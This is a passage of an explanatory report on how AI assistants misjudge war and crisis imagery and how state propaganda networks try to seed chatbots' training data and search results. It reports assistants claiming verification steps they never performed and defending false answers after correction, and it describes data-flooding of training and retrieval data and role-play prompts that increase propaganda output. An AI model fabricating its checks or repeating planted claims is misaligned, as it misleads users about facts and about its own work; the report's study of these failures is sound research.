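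| An earlier Israeli strike in Gaza, presented as damage in Israel | Recent footage from Tehran | Factnameh |
| An AI-generated crowd around a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei | Sometimes real, sometimes fake | Factnameh |

Correction can fail badly, as it did with the video of the Tehran fire, which showed burning drainage canals. Users attached notes to Grok's reply and posted the 2017 footage for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer in line with the Community Note. Grok replied that it had checked reports by the BBC, Al Jazeera and the Associated Press, and repeated that the clip came from Los Angeles. It acknowledged that strikes had caused fires in Tehran, but treated the lack of a report describing this exact scene as evidence against the video.

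Grok later deleted or lost its first reply about the Glasgow footage, but its next reply was also wrong, describing the footage as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also told users a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire was AI-generated.

### The graves in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. The strike killed 160 children and five staff members, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). RTÉ reports that analyses by the New York Times, Reuters, Bellingcat and others suggest US forces fired the missiles that hit the school.

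Grok told some users that video of the school came from the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and told others that it showed the aftermath of a 2021 ISIS attack on a school in Kabul.

A photograph of the graves dug for the victims then spread, showing more than 60 graves in rows of 20 and dozens more marked out on the ground. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok identified it as an unrelated disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. Factnameh found that Grok placed the graves in Jakarta in some replies and gave a different explanation in others. Researchers confirmed that the photograph came from Minab by comparing it with satellite imagery and other visual evidence.

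These wrong answers gave people who were already denying the strike what looked like independent confirmation. Some X users claimed that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda against the United States or Israel. Others said, as Grok did, that the pictures came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. False posts on X also seemed to have shaped Grok's answer about Kabul, the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat reported. Nobody has measured how many people changed their minds because of an assistant.

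Grok also gave correct answers about Minab. ASL19, which publishes Factnameh's work, counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh. The number rose from 3 on 27 February to 147 the next day and 214 on 1 March, and Minab was the main subject. By 8 April it had reached 560, in 17 languages. ASL19 has an interest in showing that its fact-checks matter, and a mention doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Still, Factnameh started verifying the school footage within hours, and Grok evidently found its work almost at once. Whether Grok answered a question about Minab correctly seems to have depended partly on whether its search for that question found Factnameh's work.

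### The same mistakes outside war

On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Grok described a verified clip of this as "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree", according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. It also misidentified a picture of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and attributed another scene from the attack to a tropical cyclone. It identified that scene as Bondi only after another user prompted it, TNX Africa reports.

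Bondi was a sudden attack, so it counts as a crisis here, but it involved no armies with footage to promote. Some people did publish false material quickly. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* describes a fake news site whose web address someone registered on the day of the shooting. But such material can't explain why Grok said a verified clip showed a palm tree.

Similar errors occur outside crises. In another DW *Fact check* (2025), journalists asked Grok about an AI-generated picture of a fire in an aircraft hangar. Grok linked it to real incidents at airfields in England, the United States and Vietnam, and suggested that a partly visible TikTok watermark supported the picture's authenticity. RNZ (2025) reported that in November 2025 Gemini and Copilot told AFP that a fake picture of a protest was genuine, although Gemini had generated it.

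The weakness therefore seems permanent. A crisis exposes it more often because thousands of people ask about pictures that are only minutes old. The questions change, but these cases don't show that assistants become worse at judging the same kind of picture.

### Thirty-nine errors and no error rate

Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested AI assistants on the claims it is checking. Just before it publishes an article, when its own answer is not yet online, a reporter writes a neutral question about the claim and puts it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. The reporter asks again after publication. In the first five months, the assistants made 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after.

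About 10 of the 39 items on the list concern wars, including a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates that probably circulated as war damage. Most of the rest concern British politics, protests and viral curiosities, such as a fake picture of a broken aircraft window. The eight war entries from before publication list an average of 1.75 models that got the answer wrong, slightly fewer than the average of 1.84 for the other 25 entries from that period.

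The list can't be used to calculate how often assistants fail, because it omits the number of questions they answered correctly. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers, counting each model separately. The error rate would be 30 percent if the reporters had collected 200 answers, but 6 percent if they had collected 1,000. Comparing war with other subjects would require the total number of answers for each. Ten errors would be a bad result if Full Fact had checked 12 claims about wars, but a fairly good one if it had checked 100.

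The second round of questions is more informative, because by then a correct answer was available online. Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window corrected itself. But five errors persisted, and two of them concerned wars:

- Grok still accepted a fake picture of people forming a human chain around a power plant in Iran.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that the real footage of the fire in the Emirates was AI-generated.
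- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for a protest march in London.
- Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a protest about the cost of living.

The sixth error was new. Grok corrected a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

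Google objected that Full Fact used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. The objection is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in nine of the 39 entries. Google also ran its test after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, so the result doesn't show how the website would have performed before the fact-checks came out.

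OpenAI made a similar point about developer access, and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. A model that can't open a link has to infer the picture from the surrounding text, which could greatly affect its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a fake picture of a rally in Wigan "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT called it "the East Lancs car boot sale". These answers sound more like guesses than misreadings, which suggests that the models hadn't seen the picture. Such errors are weak evidence of how well a model can analyse an image, but people who paste a link into an assistant may run into the same problem.

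The trial also included the Glasgow fire. ChatGPT said the video matched Israeli footage of a fire in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated it to October 2024. Grok had publicly given the same year. The other assistants may have found Grok's reply, or all three may have relied on the same false post. Either way, their agreement was not independent evidence.

### Why assistants misread pictures

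A reverse image search turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in a database. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that most assistants instead usually write a description of the picture and search the web for those words. This is less exact because many pictures fit the same description. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a kitchen in Morocco after an earthquake for one in Ukraine after shelling, because both showed a partly collapsed ceiling.

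The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5 percent) got the place, date and photographer all correct. Most users would find the assistants more accurate than this figure suggests, because few people need the photographer's name, which was the hardest part to get right. GPT-5 did best, getting all three correct just over a quarter of the time, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search.

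A single misleading detail can lead a model to the wrong location. Grok recognised signs of Europe in a photograph of floods in Valencia, but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and identified the location as Venice. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests 20 models for this weakness by removing or replacing the text in a photograph and comparing the locations the models give. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that misleading place names can shift the answers by hundreds of kilometres.

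Assistants also claim to have run checks that they have not run. Copilot claimed to have run several reverse image searches and extracted data that the file didn't contain, and attributed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated, saying that a "thorough reverse search" had found no copy at a reputable outlet. Even if GPT-5 had run that search, its reasoning would fail in a crisis, because a genuine photograph taken ten minutes ago has no earlier copies either. Every model in the test called at least one real photograph AI-generated.

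A model's prior knowledge can outweigh what an image shows. The clearest experiment on this is *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether satellite and aerial images showed buildings damaged by a disaster. In some versions, a sentence before the question named a place without mentioning a disaster.

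| Place named before the question | Reported damage where there was none | Detected real damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The real place, where a disaster had occurred | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

When the sentence also gave the date of the disaster, false reports of damage rose to 21.6 percent. Some models reported damage in a plain grey rectangle. In the open-weight models, which the researchers could examine internally, the name changed how the model used the information in the image, but not how well it represented the image. Improving the models' vision alone would therefore not solve the problem.

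These were overhead images and yes-or-no questions, so the percentages don't apply to news photographs. But the result fits the cases from Gaza and Minab, where assistants mistook a new event for an older one. It also suggests models may be slower to recognise damage in a town they know little about. Telling the models to rely only on the image reduced the effect of the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but they then missed much more of the real damage.

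A caption or a user's question can influence the answer in a similar way. Zhang and Wang gave five models street photographs with a true but imprecise hint, such as the name of a landmark a few kilometres away. When the picture contained few clues, the models' typical answer was about as far from the true location as the landmark was, so they were in effect repeating the hint. In a second task, the models had to judge whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed location. When they wrongly accepted a claim, they reported at least 80 percent confidence in 83.8 percent of cases. War footage rarely requires such precision, but a blurred night-time clip captioned "Tel Aviv" contains similarly few visual clues.

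### What works better

Assistants can still help find clues. CJR notes that Bellingcat, an investigative group, found some ChatGPT models better than Google Lens at working out where a photograph was taken. A suggested location is useful if someone then checks it against maps and satellite images. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that users should ask narrow questions, such as what text is visible or which details are unclear, rather than "Is this real?"

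Gemini can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark in images that Google's tools generate, according to PolitiFact. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a picture is fake, but its absence doesn't show that the picture is real, since another company's tool may have made it. General AI detectors are less dependable. NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photographs from the 2026 Iran war through five of them, and 10 of the 75 results (13.33 percent) wrongly labeled a photograph as AI-generated. One detector produced 6 of those 10 errors.

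A system designed for the task may do much better than a general assistant. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one that could analyse images and video and search both X and the web. Over three months, the system wrote 1,614 Community Notes, and raters with different political views judged them more favourably than notes people wrote on the same posts. Ratings of helpfulness don't prove accuracy, and not all the posts were about war. But the result suggests that some of the failures come from how companies build their assistants, and that better tools could reduce them.

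Progress will be difficult to measure. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 25,000 claims that professional fact-checkers examined, many with images or video, and adds new ones every quarter. In its tests, models did worse on claims published after their knowledge cutoffs, possibly because the answers to older claims were in their training data. If so, high scores on old fact-checks would overstate how well models handle a new war.

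Most of the benchmark's true claims are also corrected versions of false ones, since only about 0.3 percent of the fact-checks yielded a claim that was true without correction. A model that rejected nearly everything would therefore score well on ordinary fact-checks, as it would on NewsGuard's audits, but it would also reject the authentic photograph from Minab. A better test would include many authentic pictures from the first hours of an event.

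## Propaganda published in bulk by states

States can deliberately publish false material in enormous quantities. Data flooding is the mass publication of propaganda that may enter a model's training data or search results. Researchers also call it LLM grooming when models are the intended target.

### Training data or search results

Propaganda can reach an answer through the model's training data or through retrieval, but only retrieval can work within days. A search engine can pick up a false story the day it is published. A false story from December 2026 came too late for GPT-6 Astra's training data, no matter how many sites carry it, though it might affect a new model months later.

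NewsGuard's August 2025 audit included a fabricated report, made to look like the work of the Romanian outlet Digi24, which claimed that the speaker of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It came with an AI-generated recording of his voice. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots repeated the claim as fact and several linked to sites in the pro-Russian Pravda network.

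DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that a company can block a website from its assistant's searches, but removing propaganda from a trained model requires expensive retraining. This is less of a concern for large companies, which replace their models often anyway, but people can keep using a downloaded open model for years.

Training data could still affect a model's answers on the first day of a war if the propaganda began long before it. Russia has claimed for years that the United States develops biological weapons in Ukraine. A model that learned this claim in training might be more likely to accept a new story about a bombed laboratory, though nobody seems to have tested this.

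### The Pravda network

The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The agency had found more than 190 websites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new open model whose developers had to decide what to do about Russian propaganda. The paper puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

*Russia's Pravda network in numbers* reports that DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found more than 3.7 million articles published between the summer of 2023 and April 2025. This doesn't fit well with the figure above, probably because the two counts cover different sites. For example, DFRLab left out some sites about particular Ukrainian cities. Even without those, its count works out at nearly 6,000 articles a day.

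The sites publish almost no original material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In DFRLab's data, the most common sources were the Russian news agencies TASS, with 136,000 mentions, and RIA Novosti, with 99,000. A single French-language Telegram channel, supposedly belonging to a Russian special forces soldier, was the source for 53,600 articles.

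France was targeted most, with 394,400 articles, followed by Germany with 376,700. The main English site had 257,800. Articles appear at every hour of the day, and hidden tags link many pages to versions in other languages. DFRLab concludes that the system is heavily automated and probably relies on AI for translation.

### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network is meant to be read by machines. *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* (Xanni, 2025) quotes its reasoning that the sites have so many faults that people would struggle to use them, yet the network keeps growing quickly. Copying the same stories across many sites also seems likely to attract crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and training data.

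DFRLab adds that the network's sites are easy to crawl. They publish sitemaps, files that list a site's pages, so a crawler doesn't have to find each article by following links. This is weak evidence of a plan to influence AI, because any site that wants visitors from Google has a reason to publish one.

NewsGuard reports that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the tactic, but it doesn't show why anyone built the Pravda network, which had started well before he spoke.

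Another possible explanation for the sites' poor quality is that their operators want to impress funders by publishing millions of articles, even if few people read them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### A Russian agency's plans for 2026

Leaked files from a different operator, the Social Design Agency, are better evidence of intent. The agency is a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions. The Estonian newsroom Delfi obtained several dozen of its files and shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a file called "Projects 2026", in which one project is an AI-driven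 "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany, with over 200,000 pages already in its database.

An English translation of the file, *Projects 2026*, describes the connection with chatbots. The knowledge bases are in effect copies of Wikipedia, one for Germany and another, with more than 50,000 pages, for Armenia. For each, the agency planned to edit 100 articles a month, promote them in search engines and "train" six AI platforms on them, with a monthly target of 500.

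The file doesn't explain how an outsider would train a commercial chatbot. The agency may have meant pasting articles into conversations, which normally affects only those conversations, or getting them into the search results that chatbots use. Either way, it set a numerical target for influencing AI, which is much stronger evidence of intent than a sitemap.

Later accounts have made the plans sound larger. The Armenian news outlet CivilNet cites OCCRP's investigation as the source for a strategy to create tens of thousands of clone websites whose content would also reach language models. Laine and colleagues don't mention clone sites on that scale or chatbots as a target, and the German project's 200,000 items are pages, not websites.

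The 73 files reviewed for Bloomberg in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) are probably genuine. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the screenshots existed, almost all of which had shared one Russian internet address. European officials and researchers also told them they believed the files were real.

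It is much less clear whether the plans worked. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, created in January 2026. The sites' hosting company suspended them on 9 June, two days after an election that the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won decisively despite Russian efforts against him. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack enough editors to keep them up to date. But an assistant can still draw on an unpopular site if it appears in the assistant's search results.

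### How much has entered training data

DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these were in a single monthly release, which contains about 2 billion pages, they would make up about 1 in 50,000 of them.

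A small share of propaganda in training data could still do harm. Research on deliberate poisoning suggests that a fairly small number of documents can change how even a large model behaves. But those controlled experiments don't show that ordinary propaganda can outweigh thousands of news reports about the same war.

A model also may not have learned a text that is in the archive. DFRLab tested this by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checking whether it could complete the rest. The results varied widely.

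| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article on "biolabs" by the Russian state broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Chinese Glassbridge news sites | Mostly empty pages | Not reproduced |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, carried by Glassbridge | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

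Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Except for press releases, the text on its news sites is missing from Common Crawl's archive because the sites load it with JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. The press releases did not need JavaScript, so the crawler saved them.

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned them. Also, a model that can complete RT's story may still answer correctly when someone asks whether the laboratories exist. DFRLab's conclusion that the growing archive will "almost certainly skew" future models therefore goes further than its evidence.

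Developers can also filter the archive before training on it. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and then filtering the remaining Russian-language data by topic. As far as its developers know, no one had described such a step for Russian propaganda before. Smaller developers are the most likely to use public archives without filtering them.

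Propaganda can also reach AI assistants through better-known sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes on X. A filter that removes only the Pravda sites may miss these links. They could quickly affect Grok's answers, since Grok has treated Community Notes as evidence.

### How often chatbots repeat the network's claims

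In March 2025, NewsGuard published the best-known evidence that grooming works. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to DW's description, NewsGuard used the same three kinds of prompt as in its regular audits. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 percent of responses, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave non-responses in 18.22 percent, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

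These percentages correspond to 151 false responses out of 450. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier calculations, the margin of error is about 14 points.

More importantly, a rate of one third isn't unusually high for a NewsGuard audit. Its ordinary audit three months earlier, which tested whatever false claims were spreading that month, found a rate of 40 percent. If the Pravda network's millions of articles had an unusual influence on chatbots, chatbots should repeat its claims more often than other falsehoods, and NewsGuard's results don't show that they do. The Pravda audit establishes that chatbots repeated claims the network had published, but it doesn't establish that the network's articles were the cause.

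Alyukov and colleagues, most of them at the universities of Manchester and Bern, also object that NewsGuard did not release its full prompts or coding scheme, used obscure prompts intended to get past safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also had an unusually direct commercial interest, since it launched a service to protect AI models from foreign propaganda around the time it published the audit.

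The researchers ran their own test on 22 April 2025, with 13 questions:

- Five came from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social.
- Three were general questions on heavily covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.
- Five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

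Researchers put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a falsehood and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Only 4 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Much of the gap between 5 percent and NewsGuard's 33 percent could come from the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, while most of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for propaganda. Such prompts also made Le Chat far more likely to repeat false claims about the Iran war. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, including some that may have been weaker.

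Most of the false answers in the smaller study seem unrelated to Pravda links. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with a Pravda link but rarely supported a false claim. An auditor would therefore pick a different chatbot as the most vulnerable depending on whether they counted links or false answers.

Gemini's false answers were also inconsistent. Among pairs of its answers to the same question, 17 percent disagreed about the false claim. If Gemini had consistently repeated certain falsehoods and rejected the rest, the figure would have been near zero. If every answer had had the same 13.5 percent chance of being wrong, it would have been about 23 percent. Its errors therefore look more like unstable guesses than firmly learned propaganda, although an incompletely learned claim might produce the same pattern.

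### Volume or missing sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. The three general questions produced no links in 96 answers, while NewsGuard's questions produced 14 in 160 and the questions based on obscure Pravda stories produced 20 in 160. If grooming had worked, links should have appeared for all kinds of question, including the general ones.

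This fits the data-void explanation well, but there were only three general questions, and Copilot, the only assistant that often linked to the network, answered them a total of 24 times. A larger set might well have turned up a few links.

Treating the two explanations as rivals has a more basic problem. One question in the study was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy. If someone invents such an event, no reliable outlet will have reported it, so the invention both creates a data void and fills it. We would therefore also expect to find Pravda links only for obscure claims if propagandists were exploiting voids on purpose.

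Alyukov and colleagues accept that this could happen, but doubt that the Pravda network works this way, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Other operations are more selective. According to Lawfare, stories from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that creates false news sites, spread through so many fringe outlets that they eventually reach search results. The stories' distinctive terms make them easier to find, because few other pages contain those terms.

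The disagreement is about whether propaganda changes an assistant's answers when reliable sources exist. If volume alone is enough, a million false articles should change answers even about the main events of a war, which reliable sources also cover. If the problem is missing sources, those articles should have little effect on answers about the main events, but a handful could be enough to change an answer about an obscure claim. A direct test would count the false and reliable pages available for each of several hundred claims and measure how each count affects the error rate.

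Morgan Wack's working paper, described by NPR, has apparently done something like this. It found that errors are more common when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This gives some support to both sides, since the supply of falsehoods and the lack of reliable sources both seem to matter.

The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Of the 2,268 responses, 81 percent rejected the fabrication, 3 percent repeated it, and 16 percent would have left a reader unsure.

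The models rejected a fabricated story 93 percent of the time when a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76 percent of the time otherwise. These figures imply that such organisations had debunked only about three in ten of the stories. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same story, the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

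Something other than the fact-checks might still have made the difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also get corrections from ordinary news outlets. But when published corrections were available during training, the models echoed their particular vocabulary, which suggests that the models had learned from them. Training data can protect a model as well as mislead it, though neither effect comes soon enough for the first days of a new story.

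### Links to state media

A chatbot can cite propaganda without repeating a falsehood, and studies of the war in Ukraine often measure only the citations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions in five languages and collected 300 responses. The questions covered NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes.

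| Type of question | Example | Responses citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What are the main obstacles to peace? | 11% |
| Biased | Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war? | 18% |
| Malicious | A request for details of how Ukraine and NATO prolong the war for profit | 24% |
| All | | 18% |

The category includes openly state-run outlets such as RT and Sputnik, as well as sites with hidden links to Russian intelligence. ISD did not count how many responses made a false statement, and citing the Russian foreign ministry may be reasonable in a response about the obstacles to peace. Some of the malicious prompts also asked for sources or examples to support a pro-Russian claim, so it is unsurprising that they brought up more Russian sources.

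Only two links in ISD's investigation led to the Pravda network, which is strong evidence against the network having taken over chatbots' search results on the war in general. Alyukov and colleagues similarly found no links to the network for their general questions, which, like ISD's, were about subjects with plenty of reliable coverage. However, ISD says that outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming happens on a large scale.

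Citations to state-aligned sources can still be a warning sign. In NPR's July 2026 test, they appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or Claude may have found little else about those stories.

How an assistant presents a source may matter more than whether it cites it. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, 30 answers linked to Pravda without supporting its claim. About a third of these treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the truth was in dispute. Only one of the 30 identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

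Assistants sometimes cite sources that they can identify as unreliable. An article in Marcus's newsletter reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 cited content from the Pravda network even though both could describe it as unreliable when asked. For a known network, a list of blocked sites would be more dependable than relying on the model to judge the source.

A list of blocked web addresses can miss articles reposted on other sites. When prompted in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, but linked to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it, so blocking RT's own address would not have stopped the citation.

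### Rock stars and the prime minister of Armenia

A test by CivilNet's fact-checking unit seems at first to show that chatbots repeated a planted story months after it was exposed. In March 2026, fake videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. CivilNet exposed the videos as manipulated versions of real footage. Months later, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

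The question was much broader than the fake videos. The answers CivilNet quotes also name other people, including the singer Serj Tankian, the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet couldn't find any criticism of the government by them. The chatbots may have guessed that some famous artist of Armenian origin had criticised the government, without having encountered the videos.

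If the videos did influence them, it was more likely through retrieval than training, at least for Grok. Grok 4 Fast, the version CivilNet tested, finished training before November 2025, months before the videos appeared. CivilNet's correction was already online when it ran the test, so a search for the videos should have found it, though a search for artists who dislike Pashinyan might not have.

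For its test, CivilNet chose seven false narratives from the campaign before Armenia's June 2026 election. It wrote three types of prompt for each narrative and ran them twice in three languages, which produced 504 responses. Two language models scored the responses, and CivilNet's staff then reviewed the scores.

Only 12 of 168 answers to neutral questions repeated propaganda. Eleven of those were about the artists, and the other six narratives produced 1 false answer in 144. Leading questions did not produce more propaganda than neutral ones (4.2 percent of answers compared with 7.2 percent), perhaps because a false premise makes it easier for a model to recognise the story. When CivilNet asked the chatbots to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, the share rose to 53.3 percent.

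This failure of bulk propaganda is notable because Armenia had been the target of a long campaign. NewsGuard counted 18 false claims against Armenia's government in 13,883 posts and articles, starting 14 months before the election. If volume alone were enough to change chatbots' answers, we would expect more than one narrative in seven to cause trouble when people asked about it plainly.

### Whether flooding rises in a crisis

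DFRLab connects the Pravda network's busiest days with major news. In France, output surged on 27 February 2024, during a debate about sending French troops to Ukraine, and again on 25 August, after French police arrested the head of Telegram, Pavel Durov. Output also surged in Moldova on the day of the presidential run-off in November 2024, and in Serbia during large protests in March 2025.

DFRLab found these surges by dividing the data into three-month periods, picking out unusually busy days, and looking for events that might explain them. This method tends to produce a match because there is important news almost every day. DFRLab also notes that the articles were not always about the event. A more convincing test would list the events first and then check whether output rose after them.

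Several of the events were elections or planned meetings, not sudden crises. An operation can prepare for an election over months, as the Armenian campaign shows, but it can't prepare stories about an attack that surprises it. It can still have websites ready that search engines already index, along with software that fills them as soon as Russian media publish something. An automated network like Pravda would then produce more articles in a crisis without anyone deciding to increase its output.

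The effect of state propaganda on an assistant depends on how much reliable reporting appears at the same time. Suppose a search on the first morning of a war could find 20 false pages about an attack and 5 reliable ones. A week later, there are 200 false pages and 800 reliable ones. The amount of propaganda has grown tenfold, but its share has fallen from 80 to 20 percent. The assistant's error rate wouldn't necessarily match these shares, because search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, but the example shows why more propaganda need not lead to more wrong answers.

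Most of this research is about Russian operations. Glassbridge is the best-documented Chinese attempt, but its news sites largely failed to enter Common Crawl because of how they happened to be designed. For Iran, the evidence is mainly tests on individual false claims. In late April 2026, for example, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude on 10 claims from Iranian state-affiliated media or pro-Iran actors and 10 Russian claims. On the Russian claims, Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of 20 responses to prompts like those of typical users. Such a test can show that a state's claim appeared in an assistant's answer, but not that the state published in bulk in order to put it there.

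### The first day and the second year

The two explanations lead to different expectations for a new war.

| | First day | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Volume is enough | Old propaganda already in training data shapes answers; new stories work only through search | Errors spread to the main facts as new models learn from the accumulated articles |
| Missing sources are the problem | Errors are common even on basic facts, because little reliable reporting exists | Basic facts are mostly safe; errors remain on obscure claims that nobody has checked |

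The data suggest that, in the later stages of a war, missing sources explain false answers better than bulk propaganda does. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ISD published its results six months after that. By then the Pravda network had produced millions of articles, yet its links were almost absent from answers to broad questions about the war. The false answers about Armenia also clustered around one vague question instead of spreading across the campaign's themes.

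Propagandists still matter, because without the fabricated report about Grosu, the chatbots would have had nothing to repeat. Questions seem to be vulnerable when sources are missing, and propaganda often supplies the wrong answer. Newer models may also have learned more from the Pravda articles than Llama could, since most of the articles appeared after Llama's training ended.

No study has tested either prediction for the first day of a crisis. Alyukov's Al Jazeera article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* argues that data voids close quickly as reporting catches up. That is probably true of a missile strike on a capital full of journalists. But after a coup in a country that few reporters can enter, the void could stay open for weeks, and even a small propaganda operation might supply most of what an assistant finds.

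## How the language of the question changes the answer

People on opposite sides of a war often speak different languages, so they may ask the same assistant the same question and get different answers. The language of the question partly determines which training data and search results the assistant draws on, and governments usually have the most influence over what appears in their own country's language.

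### One airstrike in two languages

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. Its average estimate was 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

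These percentages are easy to misread, because the researchers divided each difference by the average of the two figures. Suppose GPT-3.5's average answer in Arabic was that 10 people died in the Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. A gap of 34 percent would then mean about 7 deaths in Hebrew:

(10 − 7.1) / 8.55 = 0.34.

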